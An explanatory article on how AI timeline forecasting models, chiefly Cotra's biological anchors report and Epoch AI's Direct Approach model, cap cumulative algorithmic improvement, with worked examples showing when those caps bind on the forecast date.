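# Caps on cumulative algorithmic improvement in AI timeline models

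## How these models date transformative AI, and the two ways they count better algorithms

AI timeline models forecast quantitatively when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. One family of these models forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and treats computation as the scarcest input. The forecaster estimates how much computation training such a system would take, projects how much the largest developers will be able to afford each year, and takes the first year in which they can afford enough as the forecast date.

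Better algorithms complicate the comparison because researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same performance with less computation. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much further these methods can improve. Several of the best-known models cap the total gain that algorithms can ever contribute, counted from a stated starting year. Their builders mostly chose the cap by judgement or by polling colleagues.

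The model that set the pattern came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation required for transformative AI from biological quantities, such as the processing that a human brain performs, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces two later models back to her method: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both adopted her way of setting the requirement and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that a date around the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that current opinion mostly runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The structure of Cotra's calculation, which includes the caps, is still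 in use.

### The crossing date

These models measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training runs use so many that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000.

The compute requirement, R₀, is the training FLOP that would suffice for transformative AI using the algorithms of a stated base year. The definition includes a base year because the same system would need more compute with the algorithms of 2012 and presumably less with those of 2030. Cotra therefore speaks of "2020 training FLOP". The hypotheses she put most weight on, which scale up present-day neural networks to the processing power of a brain, have median requirements between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. The spread depends mainly on how long the system must act before it gets a useful learning signal.

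Physical compute, C(t), is the number of FLOP that the largest training run of year t actually performs. It equals the developer's spending on the run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. For 2023, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online forecasting tool, puts spending at 61 million dollars and price-performance at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

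The two factors grow at very different rates. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while funding keeps rising, but would grow only 1.4-fold a year if funding stayed flat and the only gains came from cheaper chips. At the slower rate, it would take 22 years to repeat the roughly 2,000-fold growth that the post projects for 2022 to 2028. (Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.) No developer can indefinitely raise its spending faster than the economy grows, so C(t) in these models rises steeply at first and then flattens.

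Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains the forecast date to lay readers in terms of money. When he wrote it, training a model of the required kind would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. The forecast date is when that cost falls to what AI companies can spend.

The rest of the argument uses an example with invented numbers. R₀ is 10³⁰ FLOP, and the largest training run in the base year uses 10²⁴ FLOP, a gap of 6 OOM. Physical compute grows tenfold every two years, or half an OOM a year. If algorithms never improved, the largest run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP after twelve years.

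### Two conventions and one condition

Now let algorithms improve, with A(t) as their efficiency gain since the base year. A starts at 1, and A = 16 means that the same performance takes one-sixteenth of the compute. Forecasters often measure this progress by its halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed performance to fall by half. Suppose the halving time is one year, so that A doubles annually.

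One convention applies the gain to the requirement, which then falls over time:

R(t) = R₀ / A(t)

Transformative AI becomes affordable when C(t) ≥ R(t). This is how Cotra set up her forecast, with a requirement that shrinks from its 2020 level. The other convention leaves the requirement where it was and applies the gain to the compute. The result is effective compute,

E(t) = A(t) × C(t)

and the date arrives when E(t) ≥ R₀. Epoch AI defines it as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would have taken if algorithms had not improved. In the running example the two sets of books look like this (all columns except the first and third are in FLOP):

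| Years after base year | Physical compute C | Gain A | Falling requirement R₀ / A | Effective compute A × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 10²⁶ | 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 | 10²⁷ | 64 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 8 | 10²⁸ | 256 | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |

By both ways of counting, the largest run is still too small in year 6 and large enough in year 8, with the exact crossing after seven and a half years. The two methods agree because they express the same condition. At the crossing C(t) = R₀ / A(t), and multiplying both sides by A(t), which is always positive, gives A(t) × C(t) = R₀. Davidson (2023) says in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that better software decreases the compute required or, "equivalently", increases the effective compute available.

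Davidson writes effective compute as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. On a logarithmic scale this product becomes a sum, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the three factors, which makes such forecasts easy to check by hand. In the example, physical compute contributes 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and algorithms contribute 0.3 OOM, or one doubling, for a total of 0.8 OOM a year. At that rate, a gap of 6 OOM closes in 7.5 years.

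The choice between the two conventions is mostly a matter of convenience. A falling compute requirement keeps physical compute as a separate quantity, which a sceptic can compare with budgets and chip sales. Effective compute is more convenient when a model has many milestones, because a single rising curve can pass a series of fixed thresholds. Davidson needs this because he studies the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, a gap he guesses is 4 OOM of effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which predicts how long a task AI agents can complete, also uses a term A to convert training compute into effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* even presents Cotra's forecast, which used a falling requirement, in terms of effective compute without noting the change.

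Real forecasts use probability distributions instead of the single numbers used here. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random values for the requirement T, algorithmic gain A, investment I and price-performance F. Its probability of transformative AI by year t is the share of draws in which A × I × F > T. This is the same crossing condition, with C written as I × F.

Both conventions depend on R₀ being finite. Davidson lists as a notable assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that algorithmic progress only reduces that amount. The objection Karnofsky hears most often from people who think the method is too aggressive is that perhaps no amount of trial-and-error training with present methods would be enough. If they are right, A is undefined for the algorithm that finally succeeds, because A is a ratio and its numerator, R₀,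 is infinite.

### Where the choice of convention matters

The algebra above used a single A, but Cotra has six hypotheses about the requirement, each derived from a biological quantity (she calls them anchors), and algorithms do not improve equally under all of them. Epoch AI notes in its visual guide to her report that she had efficiency double every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor. Because the gain differs by hypothesis, a single curve of effective compute cannot cover them all. Suppose algorithms top out at a factor of 100 under one hypothesis and 100,000 under another. Late in the century, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would then count as 10³² effective FLOP under the first and 10³⁵ under the second. A forecaster can still get the right dates by keeping a separate effective-compute curve for each hypothesis, but it is much simpler to let each requirement fall at its own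 rate to its own floor.

A second complication is that the gain from better algorithms, A, may depend on the size of the training run as well as on the year. On a plot of performance against training compute, A is the horizontal distance between the line for old algorithms and the line for new ones, which lies further left. That distance is a single number only if the lines are parallel, a simplification that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out in its own definition of effective compute. The experiments in *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggest that the lines spread apart as compute grows for some important innovations, which would make A larger for larger runs. A forecaster using a falling requirement needs the gain at the level of transformative AI, while one computing effective compute year by year may be inclined to use the gain measured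 on each year's models. The two gains are the same in the year when the largest run reaches transformative AI, but a forecaster who applies a gain measured on small models to a run 100,000 times larger will get the date wrong.

Cotra and Davidson count from 2020 and Epoch AI's interactive model counts from 2023, so their requirements and caps must be converted to the same base year before they can be compared. If algorithms improved by a factor G between the two years, converting from 2020 to 2023 means dividing the requirement by G and subtracting log₁₀ G orders of magnitude (OOM) from the cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. At eight months, three years contain four and a half halvings, a factor of about 23 or 1.4 OOM, so a cap of 3 OOM from 2020 would become a cap of only 1.6 OOM from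 2023. Anyone who pairs a 2023 requirement with a cap counted from 2020 counts those three years of algorithmic progress twice.

### What a cap commits a forecaster to

In these terms a cap of K OOM is a ceiling on A(t):

A(t) ≤ 10^K in every year t

Some modellers let algorithmic progress continue until it reaches the cap and then stop, while others let it slow as it nears the cap. Both approaches set a minimum for the compute requirement. Since R(t) = R₀ / A(t) and A(t) never exceeds 10^K, R(t) never drops below R₀ / 10^K. For example, a cap of 3 OOM on a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP implies that no algorithm will ever train a transformative system with less than 10²⁷ FLOP.

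A cap on algorithmic improvement is a far stronger claim than it looks in a spreadsheet. While a halving time describes how fast a research field moves, a cap covers every algorithm that anyone will ever find, including those nobody has thought of yet. In a forecast that stops at 2100, as Cotra's does, it covers only algorithms found before then, but that still leaves decades of research. The cap also applies to methods unlike today's, because the crossing condition has no separate term for them. This is broader than Davidson's description of his framework as concerning improvement within the current paradigm, which might suggest a cap only on methods descended from present ones.

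Karnofsky says Cotra's forecast could be too late if someone finds a much more efficient approach to training, or directly programs some of what the brute-force method has to learn, and he finds it hard to rule out such ingenuity. Under a hard cap, no such discovery can push the requirement below its floor. A forecaster can allow for one indirectly by giving some weight to a hypothesis with a lower R₀, or by treating K itself as uncertain, as Epoch AI does.

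The floor is also better than K for comparing models, because the same K leaves different floors when the starting requirements differ. Taking 3 OOM off 10³¹ FLOP leaves 10²⁸, while taking 3 OOM off 10³⁸ leaves 10³⁵, which is ten million times more. The floor does not depend on the base year either. Converting from 2020 to 2023 divides both R₀ and 10^K by the same G, so their ratio stays the same.

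A cap changes the forecast only if algorithms reach it before the forecast event, in which case it is called a binding cap. In the running example, algorithms have gained 2.3 OOM by the time of the crossing, so a cap of 3 OOM would not affect the date. With a cap of 1 OOM, algorithms would reach the cap after a little over three years, physical compute would have to supply the other 5 OOM, and the crossing would come after ten years instead of seven and a half. High requirements make binding caps more likely because they give algorithms more years to reach the cap.

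### Why have a cap at all

The case for some ceiling is that the compute requirement cannot keep halving forever. If it starts at 10³⁰ FLOP and halves every eight months, the slowest of the three recent estimates, it falls to about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP after 65 halvings, or 43 years. A pocket calculator doing a thousand operations a second could then train an expert in any subject within a year. After 100 halvings, or about 67 years, the requirement is less than a single operation, which is impossible on any theory of intelligence. Both dates fall within a forecast that runs from 2020 to 2100.

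An uncapped exponential is wrong at some point in the period these models cover, at least at recent rates of improvement. Epoch AI gives this kind of reason for including what it calls an algorithmic progress limit, saying that one should not expect exponential growth in efficiency to continue indefinitely. The argument is sound but weak, because it establishes only that a ceiling exists. It rules out a gain of 30 orders of magnitude (OOM) on a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, but it doesn't establish whether the ceiling is 2 OOM or 12, and the forecast dates depend on where in that range the ceiling lies.

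### Limits downward and limits upward

A limit on algorithmic progress can mean either the least compute that could suffice for a fixed capability or the most capability that a fixed amount of compute could yield. The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* concerns progress toward the first limit, in which later models match an earlier one with less compute. Davidson's guess that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year depends on progress toward the second. He expects human-level AI to multiply research on algorithms more than tenfold, and the improved algorithms would then have to get more capability from much the same stock of chips.

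If the lines in the performance plot were parallel for all algorithms and at all scales, the two limits would be the same number. In general they can differ enormously. For example, if a base-year method needs a million FLOP to learn perfect play at noughts and crosses, no later method can improve on it by more than 6 OOM, because any learner must perform at least one operation. This downward limit is low, and we can't infer from it what an ideal algorithm could do with 10²⁵ FLOP. The same is true of the limit for reaching a fixed score on an image-recognition test or matching the abilities of a particular chatbot. Efficiency gains on such a target may stop because the target is easy, while gains on harder ones continue.

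A model that dates transformative AI should use the downward limit in its crossing condition, taken at a single very demanding capability. No system had reached that capability when the modellers chose their numbers, so nobody could measure the limit there. Modellers can substitute an estimate of the downward limit for a lesser capability, or of the upward limit for today's chips, only if they have an argument that the gain would be about the same in both cases.

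## The fixed caps in Cotra's biological anchors report

Across Cotra's six anchors, the median compute requirement with 2020 algorithms ranges from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The caps on algorithmic improvement range from 2 to 5 OOM, and anchors with larger requirements have larger caps.

### The six anchors

Two of the anchors count operations that biology has already performed. The lifetime anchor equates the requirement with the computation one human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor equates it with the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, treating natural selection as one very large search that eventually produced the human brain. According to Epoch AI's visual guide, Cotra adjusted these raw counts before using them. For example, the lifetime count was about 10²⁷ FLOP, but she chose a median ten times higher, partly because human-made things are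 usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The other four anchors start from the brain's processing rate. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is ten times her central estimate for the brain. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second.) The training requirement is then a product of three terms:

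training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the processing rate. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the subjective time before the model gets a useful learning signal. N is the number of such horizons the model needs to train on, and it grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network).

The short-horizon anchor assumes that a present-day type of neural network, scaled up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, could learn what it needs with horizons of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. For the same network, the medium-horizon anchor assumes horizons of 1,000 to a million seconds (up to about 12 days), and the long-horizon anchor assumes horizons of a million to a billion seconds (up to about 32 years). The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, so it needs much less training data.

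### The rates and the caps

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Cap | Median requirement in 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 10²⁶ |
| Short-horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium-horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long-horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM | 10³⁴ |
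| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM | 10³⁶ |

The table lists a 2 OOM cap for the short-horizon anchor, but a fall from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ is only 1.5 OOM. Most likely the cap is 2 OOM and Cotra rounded the starting point down from 3 × 10³¹. The three neural network anchors differ only in H, and each band of horizon lengths is 1,000 times the one before, so their medians should be about 3 OOM apart. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ therefore implies 3 × 10³¹ for short horizons and 3 × 10³⁷ for long ones. Taking 2 OOM off the short-horizon figure gives 3 × 10²⁹, which matches the table. Rounding would also explain why Epoch AI gives about 10³² and 10³⁷ for the short and long anchors, where Cotra's list has 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

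It is less clear whether progress stops dead at the cap or slows as it approaches. Cotra's spreadsheet has two entries per anchor for algorithms, a halving time and a maximum improvement by 2100, and none for how sharply the curve bends. The simplest curve these two numbers define is a straight fall (on a logarithmic scale) to a flat floor:

R(t) = the larger of R₀ × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h) and R₀ / 10^K

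where h is the halving time and K the cap in OOM. A very gentle bend fits her figures less well. If progress had started at the listed rate and then slowed in proportion to the OOM still left, the evolution anchor would stand near 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP in 2100, about three times the listed figure. Her rounding is loose enough that this is only weak evidence. A sharper bend, in which the excess over the floor halves every h years, would fit just as well as an abrupt stop, and the choice between those two hardly matters. On the date when the straight line hits the floor, the bending curve is at twice the floor, a difference of 0.3 OOM, and it closes half of what remains with each further halving time.

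### When algorithms reach the caps

One OOM is 3.32 halvings, so with a halving time of h years, algorithms reach a cap of K OOM after 3.32 × K × h years. For the medium-horizon anchor, that is 3.32 × 3 × 2, or just under 20 years. Counting from 2020, algorithmic progress ends in about 2040 under the short- and medium-horizon anchors, 2043 under the lifetime anchor, 2047 under the long-horizon anchor, 2050 under the genome anchor and 2053 under the evolution anchor.

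The model's median date for transformative AI is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Algorithmic progress reaches five of the six caps by then. According to Epoch AI, Cotra put 65% on the three neural network anchors together, 10% on the genome anchor and 5% on the lifetime anchor, for a total of 80% on those five. She put 10% on the evolution anchor and the remaining 10% on the possibility that all six put the requirement far too low. Most of the probability is therefore on hypotheses under which algorithmic progress has stopped by the median date, and only cheaper chips and bigger budgets can bring transformative AI closer.

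These years are a little early if the halving starts later. Cotra's projections run from 2025 to 2100 because she expected spending to grow unusually fast before 2025, and her spreadsheet has a separate entry for how much each requirement has changed by 2025. If that entry stays at zero, each requirement begins in 2025 at its 2020 level, and every year above becomes five years later. The genome cap is then reached in 2055, after the median date, and the long-horizon cap is reached on the median date.

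The overall median is also a crude yardstick, because whether a cap binds depends on when that anchor's own requirement becomes affordable. Her 2020 inputs are enough for a rough check. She assumed a training run costing 1 billion dollars in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The price of compute then halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which happens in the early 2040s if that economy is the United States and grows by 3% a year. Comparing this path with each anchor's median requirement gives:

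| Anchor | Algorithms reach the cap | Median requirement becomes affordable | Does the cap bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2043 | about 2028 | No |
| Short-horizon | 2040 | about 2036 | No |
| Genome | 2050 | about 2042 | No |
| Medium-horizon | 2040 | about 2044 | Yes, narrowly |
| Long-horizon | 2047 | about 2060 | Yes |
| Evolution | 2053 | late 2070s | Yes |

The tightest caps matter least. Cotra caps algorithmic improvement at two orders of magnitude under the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which is very little for 80 years of research, but developers can afford the required compute before algorithms improve that much. The caps bind under the anchors with the largest compute requirements, even though Cotra allowed the most improvement there, because developers take so long to afford those training runs that algorithms reach the cap first.

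The table uses medians, and each anchor is really a wide spread of possible requirements. On this compute path the short-horizon cap binds for any requirement above about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which is more than ten times the median but well within the range she considered. The medium-horizon cap binds for anything above about 5 × 10³³, which takes in more than half of that anchor's distribution. (With the halving delayed to 2025, the medium-horizon anchor becomes a near tie, with the run affordable in about 2044 and the cap reached in 2045.)

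### Where the rates came from

Cotra's model has four main components: the 2020 requirements, algorithmic progress, compute prices and spending. She wrote that she had spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress and had done very little research into its trends. Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes these passages with their page numbers.

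Cotra took the halving times from two publications. The first was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also mention commercial software for solving mixed integer programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers), whose solving time on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. The second publication was Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress in six fields. Cotra chose not to examine it in detail because Grace wrote most of it before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into compute for a fixed task. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra relies instead on Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

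She then lengthened these halving times to between 2 and 3.5 years, which is 1.5 to 2.6 times the 16 months for image classifiers. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, which large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody can work directly on the requirement for transformative AI, because nobody has trained such a system. That requirement can fall only as a by-product of other work, such as a better image classifier whose design happens to carry over. She added that halving it might take separate advances in several abilities, such as vision, language and motor control.

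These are sensible reasons to lengthen the halving time, but they don't determine by how much. Cotra gave no formula, and said there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust in the other direction. Hadshar tried to reconstruct a formula by guessing that the lower end of the unadjusted range was 14 months, which would imply a multiplier of about 1.7 to reach Cotra's 24 months. But a single multiplier cannot reproduce Cotra's choices, because she also varied the halving time by anchor, assuming slower progress for anchors with lower requirements.

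### Where the caps came from

Neither publication bears on how much improvement is possible in total. Cotra's one argument for the caps was that a hypothesis on which the requirement is already very low, such as the lifetime anchor, should also imply that further progress would be difficult, with less room to reduce the requirement. She gave this as her reason for forecasting algorithmic progress separately for each anchor.

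The argument supports the order of the caps but doesn't determine their sizes. Caps of 0 to 3 OOM or of 2 to 12 OOM would both be consistent with it. It is also more persuasive for some pairs of anchors than for others. The least compute that any algorithm could need, the floor, does not depend on how wasteful the algorithms of 2020 were. Two hypotheses that disagree only about that waste should have the same floor, so the one with the higher requirement should get a cap larger by the full difference between their requirements. Hypotheses that disagree about how hard the task is can have different floors, because a harder task may need more compute under any algorithm.

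Cotra's anchors mix the two kinds of disagreement. The evolution anchor is largely about waste, since it sets the requirement at the computation a blind search over hundreds of millions of years would have used. The difference between short and long horizons is partly about the task, since planning over years may need feedback that takes years to arrive. It is also partly about method, because Cotra discusses strategies researchers might use to shorten the horizon of a problem that looks long at first. Such a strategy could reduce the requirement by several OOM at once. Moving from the middle of the long band to the middle of the medium band divides H by 1,000, which would use up 3 of the 4 OOM that the long-horizon cap allows.

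In practice she applied her argument rather weakly. The medians span 13 OOM in 2020 and still span 10 OOM in 2100, when every anchor has reached its cap. The evolution anchor ends at 10³⁶ FLOP, 10 billion times the lifetime anchor's requirement in the same year. The lifetime anchor's floor is the only one below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP that a human brain performs while growing up. A 10 OOM gap may be right if transformative AI is that much harder on one hypothesis than on the other. But her argument doesn't imply that the cap should rise by one OOM for roughly every four OOM of requirement, and the caps are best regarded as round numbers that she found plausible.

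### Breakthroughs

The caps apply only to the steady progress described so far, which Cotra distinguished from what she called "breakthrough" progress. Breakthrough progress makes a training problem broadly feasible when it was previously impossible or astronomically expensive.

Cotra's model represents breakthroughs by lowering the probability that the compute requirement exceeds all six anchors. In the spreadsheet, that probability falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, and the other 7 percentage points move to the six anchors. This is a reasonable way to model an idea that makes an intractable problem tractable. It doesn't account for an idea that greatly reduces the compute needed for a problem that is already tractable, since moving probability to the anchors does not lower any of their floors.

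### How the caps blunt the halving time

A robustness check by Hadshar gives some idea of how much the caps affect this model. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the questions relevant to Cotra's inputs. Their predictions for image classification implied a halving time of 1.6 years, shorter than any of Cotra's, but they expected much slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of compute. Replacing Cotra's numbers with theirs moved the model's median to about 2090.

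Hadshar then multiplied the 1.6 years by the reconstructed factor of 1.7, to allow for transformative AI being a harder target than image classification. The results barely changed, even though the halving time was 70% longer. The caps account for much of this. The tournament spreadsheet kept Cotra's caps of 2 to 5 OOM, and even at the slower rate of 2.72 years per halving, algorithmic progress starting in 2025 reaches the largest cap by about 2070. By 2090 both versions of the forecast have the same requirements under every anchor. For forecast dates that late, even a large change to the speed of algorithmic progress has almost no effect, because the caps fix the total improvement in advance.

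### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra moved her overall median from 2050 to 2040. The input revisions that Hadshar reports concern hardware and spending. Cotra had based her 2020 price on an ageing chip, the V100, whose successor, the A100, gave two to three times as much computing power per dollar. Large companies also paid only a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, or nearly one OOM. However, a fall in the stock market made her think a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely.

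Cotra appears to have kept the 2020 caps. Hadshar's comparison, which Cotra reviewed before publication, uses the 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar but still gives Cotra's halving times as 2 to 3.5 years, and the accompanying spreadsheet still has the 2020 caps.

The update nevertheless made the caps less important. With nearly one OOM more compute in every year and the other inputs from 2020 unchanged, the median medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in about 2040, the same year algorithms reach that anchor's cap. Cotra's new overall median is also 2040. She chose that date by personal judgement and did not simply take it from the spreadsheet, but if she was right, transformative AI would arrive just as the first of her six caps took effect.

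## The uncertain cap in Epoch's Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting tool draws a new cap from a probability distribution in every simulation, whereas Cotra gave each of her hypotheses a single fixed cap. The median cap is slightly larger than Cotra's largest, and the cap allows more than a trillionfold improvement in about one in ten simulations.

### A requirement from a scaling law

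The requirement comes from language models instead of biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how a language model's error falls as the model grows and trains on more text. Some of the error can never go away, because human writing is itself unpredictable. The rest measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text. That difference determines how many tokens (word fragments) a judge must read to tell the two apart:

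tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × s / (reducible error)

The constant 1.76 corresponds to a judge who stops at 90% confidence, and the "slowdown factor" s is how much more text a human expert needs than an ideal statistician. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if an expert can't distinguish a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. The requirement is the training compute at which the scaling law predicts that level of imitation.

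Epoch AI's central values are a slowdown of 53 and about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of a typical paper. With these values, the scaling law gives roughly 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This is an upper bound, since a machine might do good science without imitating scientists. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in OOM, by five-sevenths, which lowers the central case to about 10³² FLOP. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett centres his own distribution on the same figure, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM.

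### Rate, transfer and limit

The model describes algorithmic progress with three parameters. One is the baseline rate, which is how quickly image classifiers have become more efficient. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this rate at 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which means the compute needed halves every nine months. Their 80% interval is 0.244 to 0.775 OOM a year.

A domain transfer multiplier then converts progress on image classifiers into progress towards transformative AI. Epoch AI took its values from an internal poll. The median is 0.66 and about four draws in five are below 1, so the staff leaned towards expecting slower progress than in computer vision. Barnett gives a possible reason in the framework essay. Researchers can do better on an image test by inventing better general learning methods or by finding tricks that help only on that test, and measured progress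 on the test includes both. Cotra lengthened her halving times for similar reasons. A multiplier of 0.66 makes the halving time about 1.5 times as long, which is at the low end of her adjustments.

The third parameter is the cap. In the appendix to the tool, Epoch AI specifies it as

L = 10^a, where a is drawn from Lognormal(1.65, 0.656)

L is the largest factor by which algorithms can ever improve, and a is the same cap in orders of magnitude (OOM). The numbers in brackets are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of a. The median cap is therefore e^1.65, or about 5.2 OOM, which is a factor of about 160,000. The 80% interval runs from about 2.2 to 12 OOM. Mistakenly applying the lognormal distribution to L instead of a would make the median cap only about a fivefold gain.

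### A limit that is nearly a corner

Let v be the gain that algorithms would have made by year t with no cap, and r the yearly rate in OOM after the transfer multiplier. The appendix gives

v(t) = 10^(r × (t − 2022))

A(t) = L × (1 − exp(−v(t) / L))

When v is far below L, the exponential is close to 1 − v/L, so A is almost exactly v. When v is far above L, the exponential is close to 0, so A is almost exactly L.

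The forecast depends on how gradually the curve moves from uncapped growth to the cap. When uncapped progress is one OOM below the cap, v = L/10 and A = L × (1 − e^−0.1) = 0.095L. This is 95% of v, so the cap has reduced algorithmic progress by only 0.02 OOM. At v = L, A is 63% of L, a reduction of 0.2 OOM. At v = 10L, A is within a hundredth of a percent of the cap. At 0.37 OOM a year, the transition from v = L/10 to v = 10L takes about five and a half years. On a chart covering several decades, the curve therefore looks like a straight line that abruptly goes flat.

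The turn is sharp because Epoch AI applies the formula to the improvement factor. If the formula were applied to the number of OOM instead, it would slow progress from the beginning. Under a cap of 5.2 OOM, for example, it would reduce an algorithmic gain of 4.2 OOM to 2.9. As the equations stand, treating the cap as a hard stop introduces very little error, and the forecast date depends on the cap's value.

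The text describes the cap as a multiple of 2023 performance, but the equation counts from 2022. The difference is one year of progress, about a third of an OOM, which is small compared with a 10 OOM interval.

### Two sets of defaults

Epoch AI revised the tool several times, but the appendix still gives some old defaults. Its baseline rate is a normal distribution with mean 0.550 and standard deviation 0.156, which has an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. According to the change log, that was the default until 31 July 2023. The appendix's interval for spending growth, 34% to 91% a year, was the default until 20 October 2023. The main text has the later values, including 146% to 246% a year for spending growth.

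Some of the appendix's hardware formulas also contradict the text. One takes the larger of two numbers, but capping gains from specialised chips at 250-fold requires the smaller. Another uses the ratio between successive years' chip speeds where the text uses the growth rate. If speeds grow by 30% a year, this would cut a chip's useful life from three years to about ten months. These look like mistakes in the write-up, and the code that Epoch AI released in March 2024 would show which formulas the simulations used.

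The appendix has the only published version of the cap. The main text gives no interval for it, and the change log lists no revision. The calculations below therefore all use the appendix's cap and transfer multiplier, and differ only in the baseline rate. Multiplying the older baseline of 0.55 by the transfer multiplier of 0.66 gives about 0.37 OOM a year, and the newer baseline of 0.4 gives about 0.27.

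### When the cap binds

The published forecast has a median of 2029, a 10th percentile of 2025, and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* calls the result "a naive estimate" because it extrapolates trends and is not meant as the staff's considered opinion.

At 0.37 OOM a year, algorithmic improvement reaches the median cap of 5.2 OOM in just over 14 years, around 2036. At the newer rate, it reaches the cap around 2042. The table gives the share of sampled caps that it would have reached by various dates.

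| Year | Uncapped gain at 0.37 OOM a year | Share of caps reached | Uncapped gain at 0.27 OOM a year | Share of caps reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.6 OOM | 14% | 1.9 OOM | 6% |
| 2036 | 5.1 OOM | 49% | 3.7 OOM | 30% |
| 2050 | 10.2 OOM | 85% | 7.4 OOM | 71% |
| 2084 | 22.6 OOM | 99% | 16.5 OOM | 96% |

Few caps bind by the median date at either rate. The 14% rises to just under 20% if the rate varies between simulations as the appendix specifies, because some draws combine fast progress with a low cap. The 6% may be a little low, since using the midpoint of the newer interval of 0.244 to 0.775, which is 0.51, as the baseline would put the share at about 12%.

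However, comparing 0.37 OOM a year with a median of 2029 mixes two versions of the tool, and the older defaults gave a later median. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar got a median of 2036 from Epoch AI's defaults, before entering forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Algorithms progressing at 0.37 OOM a year reach the median cap in that same year, so about half the caps would be binding by then. Her post also lists a slightly later default for the baseline, 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year, beside the same result. With that default, the share is about a third.

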